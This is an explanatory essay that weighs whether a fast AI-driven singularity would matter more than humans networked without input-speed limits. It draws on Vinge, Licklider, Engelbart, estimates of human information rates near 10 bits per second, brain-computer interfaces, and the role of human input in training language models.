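# Would a fast AI-driven singularity matter less than a humanity networked without the limit of human input speed?

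## What is being compared

An AI-driven singularity would be a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that change outruns human prediction and control. A networked humanity would be a great many people linked to one another, and to machines, closely enough to think and act partly as one system. People already have networks, of course. What they lack, on one view, is a fast way of putting anything into them, because most people read much faster than they type, and speech is only a partial remedy. The modest form of this view is that slow input limits how fast people can train or direct machines. The much stronger form is that a connected humanity freed from the limit would change the world more than strong AI would, even if the AI improved itself quickly. (Strong AI means AI that does cognitive work in general at least as well as people.)

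The ideas on both sides date from the first half of the 1960s, when few people had ever sat at a computer.

### The intelligence explosion and the four routes

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people needed to make. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That did not happen,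 but his guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has proved more accurate.

The definition guarantees that the machine can improve on its makers' design, but not that each improvement will be large or that the next will come sooner than the last. Without those guarantees, the process could still be slow, so the argument alone does not show that a singularity would be *fast*.

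Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) turned the intelligence explosion into a claim about history. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which people must discard their old models of the world because something more intelligent than they are is driving progress. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's passage, including its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

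He saw four ways to get there. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably consider the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve natural human intellect. Comparing a singularity with a networked humanity sets AI against networks and interfaces. It leaves out biology, since a person with a better brain would still have to type.

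Vinge drew much the same line. He grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought IA would be easier than AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on people ought to be easier than working out what people are and then building machines that are all of that. He thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed projects such as chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and office networks designed to treat a working group as a "combination organism". He regarded the Internet as the fastest-moving IA project.

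He claimed only that the effects would be equally large, which is a separate question from how easily each could be achieved. Network and interface research, in his view, held something "as profound (and potentially wild) as artificial intelligence". He also expected any of the four routes to end in a singularity. In his vocabulary, then, a sufficiently powerful networked humanity would itself be a singularity, so the comparison makes sense only with the qualifier "AI-driven".

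Bandwidth (the amount of information a link can carry per second) matters more in Vinge's essay than the essay's reputation as an AI prophecy suggests. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different order. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought a central feature would be the ability to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allow, so that minds could copy and merge parts of themselves. This is the essay's best support for the idea that faster links between people would change more than the pace of their work.

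The value of fast data exchange supports the case for an AI-driven singularity at least as well as the case for a networked humanity, because software can already exchange data at high rates and people would need surgery. Vinge's figures for direct links into the brain start at 100 bits per second, which he thought would be of great use to stroke victims who would otherwise be limited to menus. A connection to the optic trunk could carry about a million bits per second, but only if engineers knew the fine structure of the visual system and could place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. He thought it would be vastly harder still to add a high-bandwidth link alongside the brain's existing paths.

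### Strong AI, bits and two kinds of limit

The philosopher John Searle used the term "strong AI" in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally understand things and have mental states. He argued that the thesis is false. In this comparison, the term refers only to performance, so a machine could qualify without having any inner life.

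Vinge allowed that there might never be a singularity if Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose were right about machines. That is a fair concession to Penrose, who argued that human minds do things no computation can. But it concedes too much to Searle, because a machine that designed better machines while understanding nothing would still set off Good's chain of successors.

The basic quantity on the human side is input speed, the rate at which a person can put information into a machine or a message by typing, speaking or other means. The familiar measure, words per minute, counts padding as well as substance. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, instead measures information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would therefore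 convey five bits per stroke.

The information rate is the useful information a person conveys per second, measured in bits. Ordinary text carries far fewer bits than a count of keystrokes suggests, because keys are far from equally likely. Most letters are partly predictable from the ones before them, and in English a *u* after a *q* adds almost no information. A person can type faster without raising the information rate.

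Two kinds of limit could hold that rate down. A channel limit comes from the body or device that carries the message. For example, a typist copying out a finished letter might go faster with a better keyboard. A source limit comes from how fast a person can form and choose what to say. Someone writing a letter of condolence pauses to think between sentences, and a better keyboard wouldn't shorten those pauses. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it without using muscles or senses in the usual way. It addresses channel limits, but it is much less obvious whether it could ease a source limit.

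### Licklider and Engelbart

The complaint about narrow channels between people and computers is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be coupled so tightly that together they would think as no human brain ever had. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", but with nervous systems that run many channels in parallel. He thought input and output equipment was the least advanced part of data processing. The computers generally available then offered almost no immediate communication better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a shared surface on which person and machine could draw graphs and write equations to each other. He also discussed speech recognition, partly because generals and company presidents could not be taken away from their work to learn typing.

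He had also tried to find out where a technical worker's time goes by tracking his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the relations as soon as the plots were finished. Once, he spent several hours calculating to make six experimenters' results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. This was one man observing himself, as he admitted, but his record suggests that slow input accounted for only a small part of the lost time. He spent some hours instructing an assistant how to plot, but most of the loss was clerical work that a machine could take over and that a faster typewriter would not have shortened much.

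Licklider also observed that instructions to computers specify courses, meaning every step in order, while instructions to people specify goals and a criterion for telling when the job is done. Goals take far fewer words, so a slow typist can command much more work from a machine that accepts them. Such a machine is now called an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps after a person or program has set the goal. Its leverage is the human work it replaces divided by the human time spent instructing it, answering it and checking its output. High leverage weakens the case for faster typing, though people still have to answer the agent and check its work.

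He did not think the partnership would last. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and presented symbiosis as an interim arrangement. An Air Force study group had estimated 1980 as the date when machines could do much militarily significant thinking. That left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. The founding document of the interface tradition therefore contradicts the strong claim about the long run, although he expected the years before machine dominance to be intellectually the most creative in history.

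Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, put the channel problem in its most general form. He wrote in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that a person's entire effect on the world stems essentially from what he can transmit through his "limited motor channels". Engelbart's goal, as he later defined it in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), was to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. He first rejected the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, but then adopted it. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods, and he did not intend to raise anyone's native intelligence.

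Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick to show that the means of writing affect thought. Writing with it was slower and less precise, hurried writing had to be larger, and copying a passage out twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart then asked what a civilisation would look like if this had been its only way of writing. People would have kept records differently, which would have changed commerce and government, and the effort involved would have discouraged them from doing calculations or writing long arguments.

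The brick on the pencil shows that making a channel much worse can cripple what depends on it, but it does not establish that making an adequate channel better brings gains on the same scale. The hand is plainly what slows the writer down while the brick is attached, but once it is removed, the slowest part may be somewhere else. Engelbart had a partial answer in an imaginary writing machine, with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. He argued that easier revision would let a writer manage more complicated trains of thought, which would make other new procedures practical in turn. That is a reason to expect better tools to do more than save time, but the machine in this example saves time by rearranging existing text, and the writer still gets new words out at the same rate as before.

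### The argument in five premises

The strong claim needs five things to be true.

1. People put information out slowly.
2. Their slowness limits how fast they can train and direct machines.
3. The limit lies in the channel, and engineers can remove it.
4. People linked to one another and to machines without the limit would gain enormously.
5. That gain would exceed what strong AI brings, even if AI improves itself quickly.

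The modest claim consists of only the first two premises. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's work on its coding agent Codex, made a version of it when he named human typing speed as an underappreciated limit on progress. Elon Musk's case for brain implants adds the third premise. The comparative claim requires all five, and accepting that typing is a nuisance, even a serious one, gives no reason to accept the fifth.

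No text found so far defends all five premises. They are reconstructed from writers who each hold some of them, and the writers who come closest tend to stop at parity with AI, which is a good deal less than the fifth premise asserts. Gizmodo (2016) suggested that a technologically boosted brain could be "just as powerful" as AI, and just as dangerous. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further on the middle premises. It names the bandwidth for reading from and writing to the brain as the only fundamental bottleneck to merging people with AI systems, and it compares the resulting transition to the invention of language. But its author assumes that AI will improve slowly, and recommends the merger as a way for people to survive competition with AI.

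Francis Heylighen reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system because it depends on high-bandwidth interaction with the outside world through senses and movement. Superhuman intelligence could then emerge only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, a "Global Brain". If he is right, the network matters more because a singularity driven by self-contained AI never takes place. The fifth premise, by contrast, is that the network matters more even though the AI is strong and improving fast. Others deny this outright. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, asks what use it would be for a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

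The argument's second and fifth premises are also in tension. If the limit on human input speed holds back the training and direction of machines, removing it speeds up AI as well as people, and brings strong AI nearer. Once AI systems improve one another fast enough to count as a singularity, their progress largely stops depending on human input. The second premise is most plausible while people still do much of the work of improving AI, but the fifth is about a time when they do not. A defender of the fifth premise therefore has to show that the gain comes from what linked people could do with one another, not from the machines they could command.

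## How much information a person can put out per second

In 2018, researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers, who typed an average of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). Only a small fraction reached 120. Guidelines for instructional talks in English recommend 160 words a minute for comfortable listening, so the average volunteer could speak about three times as fast as they typed.

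Converting words into bits requires an assumption about how predictable the words are. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the rates for typing, speech and about ten other activities, and puts most of them near 10 bits per second.

### From words to bits

Their typist copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They allow five characters to a word and one bit to a character:

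2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

English text carries an estimated one bit per character, a figure that goes back to a 1951 paper by Shannon. That is far below the five bits per keystroke that 32 equally likely keys would give. Typists could not make up the difference by typing less predictable text, because expert typists rely on the patterns of the language and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

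The same calculation gives 13 bits per second for speech at 160 words a minute and a little over 4 for typing at 51 words a minute, the volunteers' average.

A count like this needs a rule for what to leave out. A typist also blinks and yawns, and takes 91 milliseconds over one keystroke and 92 over the next. Zheng and Meister let the task draw the line: a variation counts only if it changes the outcome, and an extra millisecond leaves the same letter on the page. In symbols,

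I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in the next second. The entropy H(A) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about which action it will be. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context C, which is the task and everything the person has done so far. For a perfect copyist, H(A|C) is zero because anyone with the manuscript could predict every keystroke, so all of H(A) counts as information.

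A skilled typist can copy text at ten bits per second. Someone writing a new text also has to decide what to say, so for composition that figure is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

Premise 1 holds whichever of these numbers is right. Zheng and Meister calculate that 10 bits per second, sustained day and night for 100 years, adds up to less than 4 gigabytes.

### Why speech comes out at 13, 20 or 39

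Christophe Coupé and colleagues reported a much higher figure for speech in a 2019 study that Zheng and Meister discuss. They analysed recordings in 17 languages and found that speakers of each convey about 39 bits per second, which they calculated by multiplying the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second. Languages that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable, so the rates are nearly equal.

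The estimates of 13 and 39 bits per second describe much the same kind of talk but differ in how much predictability they remove. Anyone following a conversation can often guess the end of a sentence from its beginning, so a count that ignores most of this context includes information the listener already had. Zheng and Meister note that Coupé and colleagues acknowledged that the true rate is lower. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 bits per second at the level of speech sounds and about 13 at the level of words, the latter an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo.

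Changing one assumption gives a figure in between, without any new measurement. If a character of English carried 1.5 bits instead of 1, speech at 160 words a minute would carry 20 bits per second. The acoustics researcher Adam Weisser estimated about 35 bits per second for speech and about 18 for text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) collects his estimates and several others.

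Speech and typing rates should be compared on the same scale. With speech at 39 bits per second and typing at 10, speech looks about four times as fast as expert typing. At one bit per character for both, speech runs at 13 bits per second and typing at 10. The figure of 39 also leaves out the emotion, intonation and speaker identity that speech conveys along with the syllables, as Xie and Alanwar observe. For instructing a machine or a colleague, the word-level count is probably the better guide, since neither needs the parts they could have guessed.

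### Taking the hands away

Typing is part of what limits the average typist's output, since the same person can talk three times as fast. To that extent, the first half of premise 3 is true. But people can already use speech recognition software instead of typing. A brain-computer interface therefore has to be faster than talking, which raises the harder question of whether speech itself limits how fast people can put out information.

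Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which movement matters little. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so recognising one means taking in 65 bits, which Cherry did at a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. Zheng and Meister argue that turning would take up far more of the time if finger speed were a serious constraint.

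A cube solver has to remember the arrangement, however, so memory might limit the rate. The card event in memory competitions demands more of memory, because contestants can look through a shuffled deck for as long as they like but can't begin to recall it until five minutes after they first saw it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, and the 2018 record holder memorized one in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits per second. In another event, contestants study binary digits for five minutes, and the record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. The rate therefore stays in the same range when people have to remember the material for minutes instead of seconds.

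The parlour game Twenty Questions comes closer to measuring thought alone. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one item among about a million (2²⁰). If the guesser wins regularly, the other player must be able to think of any of roughly a million things in the few seconds allowed. That again suggests 10 bits per second or less, though the thinking time is only a rough estimate.

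Psychologists had been making more careful estimates since the 1950s. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, Hick varied the number of options in a choice task in 1952 and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of that number, which implies that people gain information at a constant rate. Fitts then did something similar for aimed movements. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From the point at which accuracy fell, they estimated that people can select and prioritise what to process at 3 to 4 bits per second.

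| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Selecting and prioritising (Wu and colleagues) | 3–4 |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Rapid aimed arm movements | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Speech, at one bit per character | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |
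| Speech, from the information in syllables | 39 |

Apart from the first row, the numbers are Zheng and Meister's own estimates or ones they gathered from earlier studies. They call the agreement remarkable, which overstates it, since the numbers vary more than tenfold. They also warn that many of their estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and at least one seems further off than that. They give about 7 bits per second for expert play at the video game Tetris, but the inputs they state (up to 36 possible placements, at three or four pieces a second) would allow 16 to 21. "Ten bits per second" is best taken as an order of magnitude, which is precise enough here because the gains hoped for from high-bandwidth interfaces are a hundredfold or more.

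A more serious reservation is that cube inspection and card memorising are both ways of getting arbitrary material into the head, and neither involves making up a sentence. They show that some stage inside the brain is about as slow as the hands. That supports Meister's conclusion in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both authors, that the fingers and the larynx are "not a tight bottleneck", but it does not identify which stage is the bottleneck.

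Their best candidate explanation is that people think one thing at a time. Someone facing two competing tasks reliably delays the second. At a noisy party, a guest can follow any one conversation but not all of them. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence, although examining them in parallel would be a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. If they can't, they don't have a backlog of finished sentences waiting to be spoken.

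Nobody knows why thought is serial. A shortage of neurons does not seem to be the reason. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of a decision-making circuit that needs only 2,000 neurons, and they calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough to run 5,000 fruit flies. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, also speaking to Scientific American, said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but added that nobody really knows why it exists. Without knowing the cause, an engineer would not know how to start removing it. The evidence for a source limit is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it is permanent is much weaker.

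### Musk's bandwidth argument

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has made the best-known case that the channel people communicate through limits their output. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." He described the company's long-term purpose as a high-bandwidth interface that would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

This is fair as a remark about fingers, but Zheng and Meister dispute its assumption that people think much faster than their fingers can express. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second with or without an implant. They suggest that he instead use a telephone, whose designers matched its data rate to human language.

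They call the assumption "the Musk illusion" and explain it by analogy with sight. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, but a scene looks sharp and colourful all the way to the edges because people find detail wherever they choose to look. In the same way, a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second. Because all of them seem available, it feels as though they were all going on at once, but they can only happen one at a time.

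The explanation is plausible, but it cannot show that the feeling it explains is false. The claim about Musk is also still a prediction, and every figure behind it comes from people using an ordinary body.

### Disputes over the figure

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, two neuroscientists who study movement, objected in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, they accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition but deny that it holds for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that the bit rate becomes vastly higher if it includes the signals that keep people standing, let them walk and catch them when they trip. He nevertheless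 called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

This is a good objection to the title of Zheng and Meister's paper, but it does little to defend Musk, because people don't want to tell a computer the information that keeps them upright. That information matters when an interface is instead used to move a machine as if it were a limb.

Matt Angle develops that side of the argument in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He writes for Paradromics, which makes high-data-rate brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to want more bandwidth. He takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each ten positions and samples them ten times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This assumes that every combination of positions is possible and equally likely,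 and Zheng and Meister's rule would exclude most of the variation. But Angle gives a good example of what that rule leaves out. In an imaginary fairground game, a player shoots a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. The choice of hoop is worth only one bit, but the throw, which is most of the fun, needs continuous feedback among eyes, muscles and touch.

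Angle's concessions are more persuasive than his calculation because they run against his company's interest. He accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for decisions. He says a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything that person wanted to do over a 1959 telephone modem, which carried 100 bits per second. He also points out that the body has the muscles to write a different sentence with each hand while speaking, but the mind cannot keep up. He wants bandwidth for experience. A paralysed person may prefer feeling and steering a robotic arm to commanding it in words, and a blind person may want to see their children's faces rather than hear them described.

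A faster inner stream of thought is harder to rule out, because measures of behaviour miss thoughts that never reach behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts 10 bits per second as a description of what people do, but treats it as an open empirical question whether plans or meanings form faster than anyone can express them, and how large any such stream is. Zheng and Meister found one report that would be consistent with a faster stream. In 1970 a researcher described one person who could fuse two random-dot images into a three-dimensional picture after seeing them on different days. Each image had 10,000 dots and the subject saw it for two minutes, which would mean absorbing about 100 bits per second. Such a striking result should have prompted a series of follow-up experiments, but no supporting reports have appeared.

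Jiang also gives a reason to doubt that the inner stream could be faster by orders of magnitude. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of the brain's main rhythms barely changed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles determine these frequencies, because the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, and commands from the brain have to reach the muscles in time. If so, thought may be slow because the body is slow. That would make the two kinds of limit harder to separate, but it wouldn't help Musk's case, because bypassing the muscles now would not undo what evolution has already built into the brain.

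The number of bits in a message is a poor guide to how much the message achieves. Information theory measures how many alternatives a message rules out, not how much those alternatives matter. Angle observes that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a question with two possible answers. A short sentence can also call up much that speaker and listener already share, such as a language, a history or an object they can both see. Jiang describes such a sentence as an index into shared knowledge. Xie and Alanwar make the same point with a codebook, a table of codes that sender and receiver both hold. The word "car" takes a few bytes and a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, but the word is enough because the listener already knows what a car is.

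People can convey more without speaking faster by building up a shared codebook of short phrases. In experiments that Xie and Alanwar describe, pairs of people had to refer repeatedly to the same abstract figures. They first called one figure "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", but after several rounds they called it "the ice skater".

The method's weakness is that people's copies differ. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared theirs. A wide enough link might avoid this mismatch by carrying the content itself instead of an index to it. This is the most interesting thing bandwidth could offer a networked humanity, and it is close to what Vinge imagined for minds that communicate at variable bandwidths. It would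 work only if the content exists in the brain in a form that another brain could use. Jiang notes that people who envision uploading knowledge and reading thoughts take this for granted.

### What a perfect interface would do

"Bandwidth" can refer to three quantities, and Jiang's main contribution is to separate them. The first is the capacity of the device, meaning how many electrodes it has, how much of the brain they cover and how finely they record. The second is the information that software can decode from those recordings. The third is what the user confirms they meant to express. A person about to speak may have several candidate words active at once, or may prepare an action and then cancel it. A good enough decoder could pick up all of this, but the person would not have meant to express most of it.

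Extracting more information from brain signals need not let a person control a system faster. *World’s fastest brain-computer interface* reports an experiment with scalp electrodes that extracted an average of 701 bits a minute, of which participants could use only 183 to control the system. The gap arose because the task had users choose among 32 targets every 1.5 seconds, which caps control at 200 bits a minute however good the recording is. A perfect interface would have no such cap, and the remaining limit would be how fast the user could form and confirm a choice.

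A device may need to record an enormous amount of data to recover a slow signal reliably. Angle compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Engineers therefore have good reason to add electrodes even if Zheng and Meister are entirely right, so a rising electrode count is not evidence that they are wrong.

Suppose someone builds an interface that records everything relevant, makes no errors and adds no delay. If the limit lies in the channel, as Musk holds, a healthy, fluent speaker using it should produce confirmed, meaningful messages at hundreds or thousands of bits per second. Gains among paralysed patients could not show whether he is right, because injury or disease has narrowed their channel far below normal, and both sides expect an implant to help them.

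Jiang expects output to rise and then level off. It would rise at first because the user would skip the effort of moving and the software could finish words and sentences. After that, output would depend on how fast people form intentions and approve what the machine proposes. Approving a draft can be quicker than composing one, because people read faster than they type. But the extra text would come from the machine's predictions, and the person would contribute only the choices among them.

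If Sauerbrei is right that the nervous system already handles movement at a far higher rate than deliberate thought, a perfect interface might let someone operate a robot as fluently as their own body, though it would not make them write faster.

If Zheng and Meister are right, a perfect interface would raise the average typist's output from about 4 bits per second to somewhere above 10, and the typist could get most of that gain today by dictating. Someone who already speaks fluently would gain almost nothing, and two people joined by perfect interfaces would exchange messages at about the speed of a phone call.

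## Whether input speed limits how fast people can train machines

A rate of 10 bits per second would slow the training of machines only if training had to wait for people to finish typing or talking. Developers of large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting it, use four main forms of human input. They collect text that people wrote for other purposes, and they pay people to write examples of good answers, compare a model's answers, and write rubrics or principles that describe a good answer.

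### Text that people have already written

Models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, in which a model predicts the next token in a huge body of text and a program adjusts the model to make the right token more likely. A token is a word or part of a word, usually three or four characters long in English. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.

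One person working at 10 bits per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would supply

10 bits/s × 28,800 s/day × 250 days = 72 million bits = 9 megabytes

A million expert typists would supply about 9 terabytes of information a year. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of the next token in English at about 3.7 bits, which is consistent with Shannon's one bit per character. At that rate, the corpus of 32 trillion tokens holds about 15 terabytes. A million expert typists would need about 20 months to enter it, and a million people typing at the volunteers' average speed would need about four years.

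The comparison is rough, because code and other languages are not as predictable as English prose, and a large corpus probably repeats itself. But developers don't have to wait for people to type the text. People typed most of it over decades, for human readers, and a company can copy it at almost no cost. Faster keyboards might have led to more text, but only if the writers had had more to say. DeepSeek's developers also particularly emphasized scientific papers and technical reports, which suggests that high-quality text is scarcer than text in general.

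Input speed would start to matter if developers needed a new corpus of this size every year, because they would have to employ more than a million and a half expert typists full time. So the training half of premise 2 depends on how much *new* human input training needs.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and rubrics

New human input goes mostly into post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. A demonstration is an answer a person writes for the model to imitate. At five bits a word, a 300-word demonstration carries about 1,500 bits. A comparison, or preference label, records which of two answers a person prefers, and carries at most one bit, or less if the choice was predictable.

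Someone who makes one comparison a minute, at one bit per comparison, supplies a sixtieth of a bit per second, or 1/600 of an expert typist's rate. The click takes about a second, and the person spends the rest of the minute reading two answers and choosing between them. Meta trained its Llama 2-Chat model on over 1.4 million human comparisons. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites that figure for contrast with its own much smaller dataset. An expert typist could type 1.4 million bits in 39 hours, but judging that many comparisons at one a minute would take one person nearly twelve years of full-time work.

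If entering information takes up a fraction *f* of a job's time, making the entry instantaneous speeds up the job by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). The table gives this factor for three jobs, based on assumed lengths and the volunteers' average of 51 words a minute.

| Job | Information supplied | Time spent typing or clicking | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers (1 minute) | at most 1 bit | 1 second | 1.02 times |
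| Write a 300-word demonstration (30 minutes) | about 1,500 bits | 6 minutes | 1.25 times |
| Write a 500-word rubric (2 hours) | about 2,500 bits | 10 minutes | 1.09 times |

Input speed would limit training most if people wrote demonstrations without stopping to think. They would spend nearly all their time typing and could work about three times as fast by dictating. But this applies only to answers that need no thought, and developers have little reason to buy those when models already produce fluent text.

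A person writes a rubric once, and an AI system can then use it to grade any number of answers. The grades depend on both the rubric's 2,500 bits and what the grader learned from human text about the meaning of words like "accurate" and "polite". The rubric can be short because its writer and the grader share these meanings.

### Methods that need little fresh human input

Grading by rubric is a kind of AI feedback, in which a model makes judgements that people used to make. Anthropic popularised the approach in 2022 with constitutional AI, which has a model criticise and compare answers using a short list of written principles. People still have to choose the principles and check that the grader applies them sensibly, but the number of judgements no longer depends on how many people are available to make them.

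Models can also supply the demonstrations, so nobody has to type them. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different fields, then combined their skills in a single model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the new model writes answers and learns, at each token, from how the specialists would have continued them.

Self-play needs no human examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, began with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It played random moves at first and became stronger than the best earlier programs by playing against itself. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so games stay close and their results stay informative. But the method needs rules that determine who has won, and most human work has no such rules.

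Some models can be trained without people marking their attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems many times, and a program checks the results, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code to see whether it passes its tests. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. People still write the problems and the tests.

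David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, meaning from what happens when they act. Part of their reason is that the knowledge extracted from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us*). This supports half of the claim about input speed, since it implies that people aren't producing useful new data fast enough. But Silver and Sutton propose to stop depending on people's output, and if that works, a faster interface for people would arrive too late to matter much.

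Their prediction fits Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises this as the view that machines which learn with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge have beaten those that rely on human insight. It's still a prediction, and learning from experience has delays too, since an agent that designs batteries would have to wait to find out how long they last.

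### One bit per attempt

Rewards from a program have a weakness that seems to favour human teachers. A pass-or-fail result, like a preference label, carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If the model passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches 1 when the model passes half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the values away from that point as 0.81 bits at a pass rate of one in four and 0.54 at one in eight. A model that always fails learns nothing from failing again. The result also says nothing about where the attempt went wrong, and *STRIDE* (2026) points out that two attempts with quite different errors can get the same score.

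In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pre-training does. He estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a single bit after a long chain of reasoning, which runs to more than 10,000 tokens, and the hardest tasks that models could manage at the time probably took about a million. For projects that last a month, Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman's remark that one bit of learning per month is slow progress.

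Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts and so from at most 5.3 million bits. An expert typist entering 10 bits a second could supply that many in less than 19 working days, which suggests that human input speed was not what limited this training.

A person couldn't train a model by typing in the right bits, because they would not know which bits to type. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards from demonstrations. Across many attempts, the features that help a model succeed correlate with the reward, while the irrelevant ones cancel out. A demonstration carries far more information, but nothing marks which parts matter, so the model has to learn the incidental wording along with the method.

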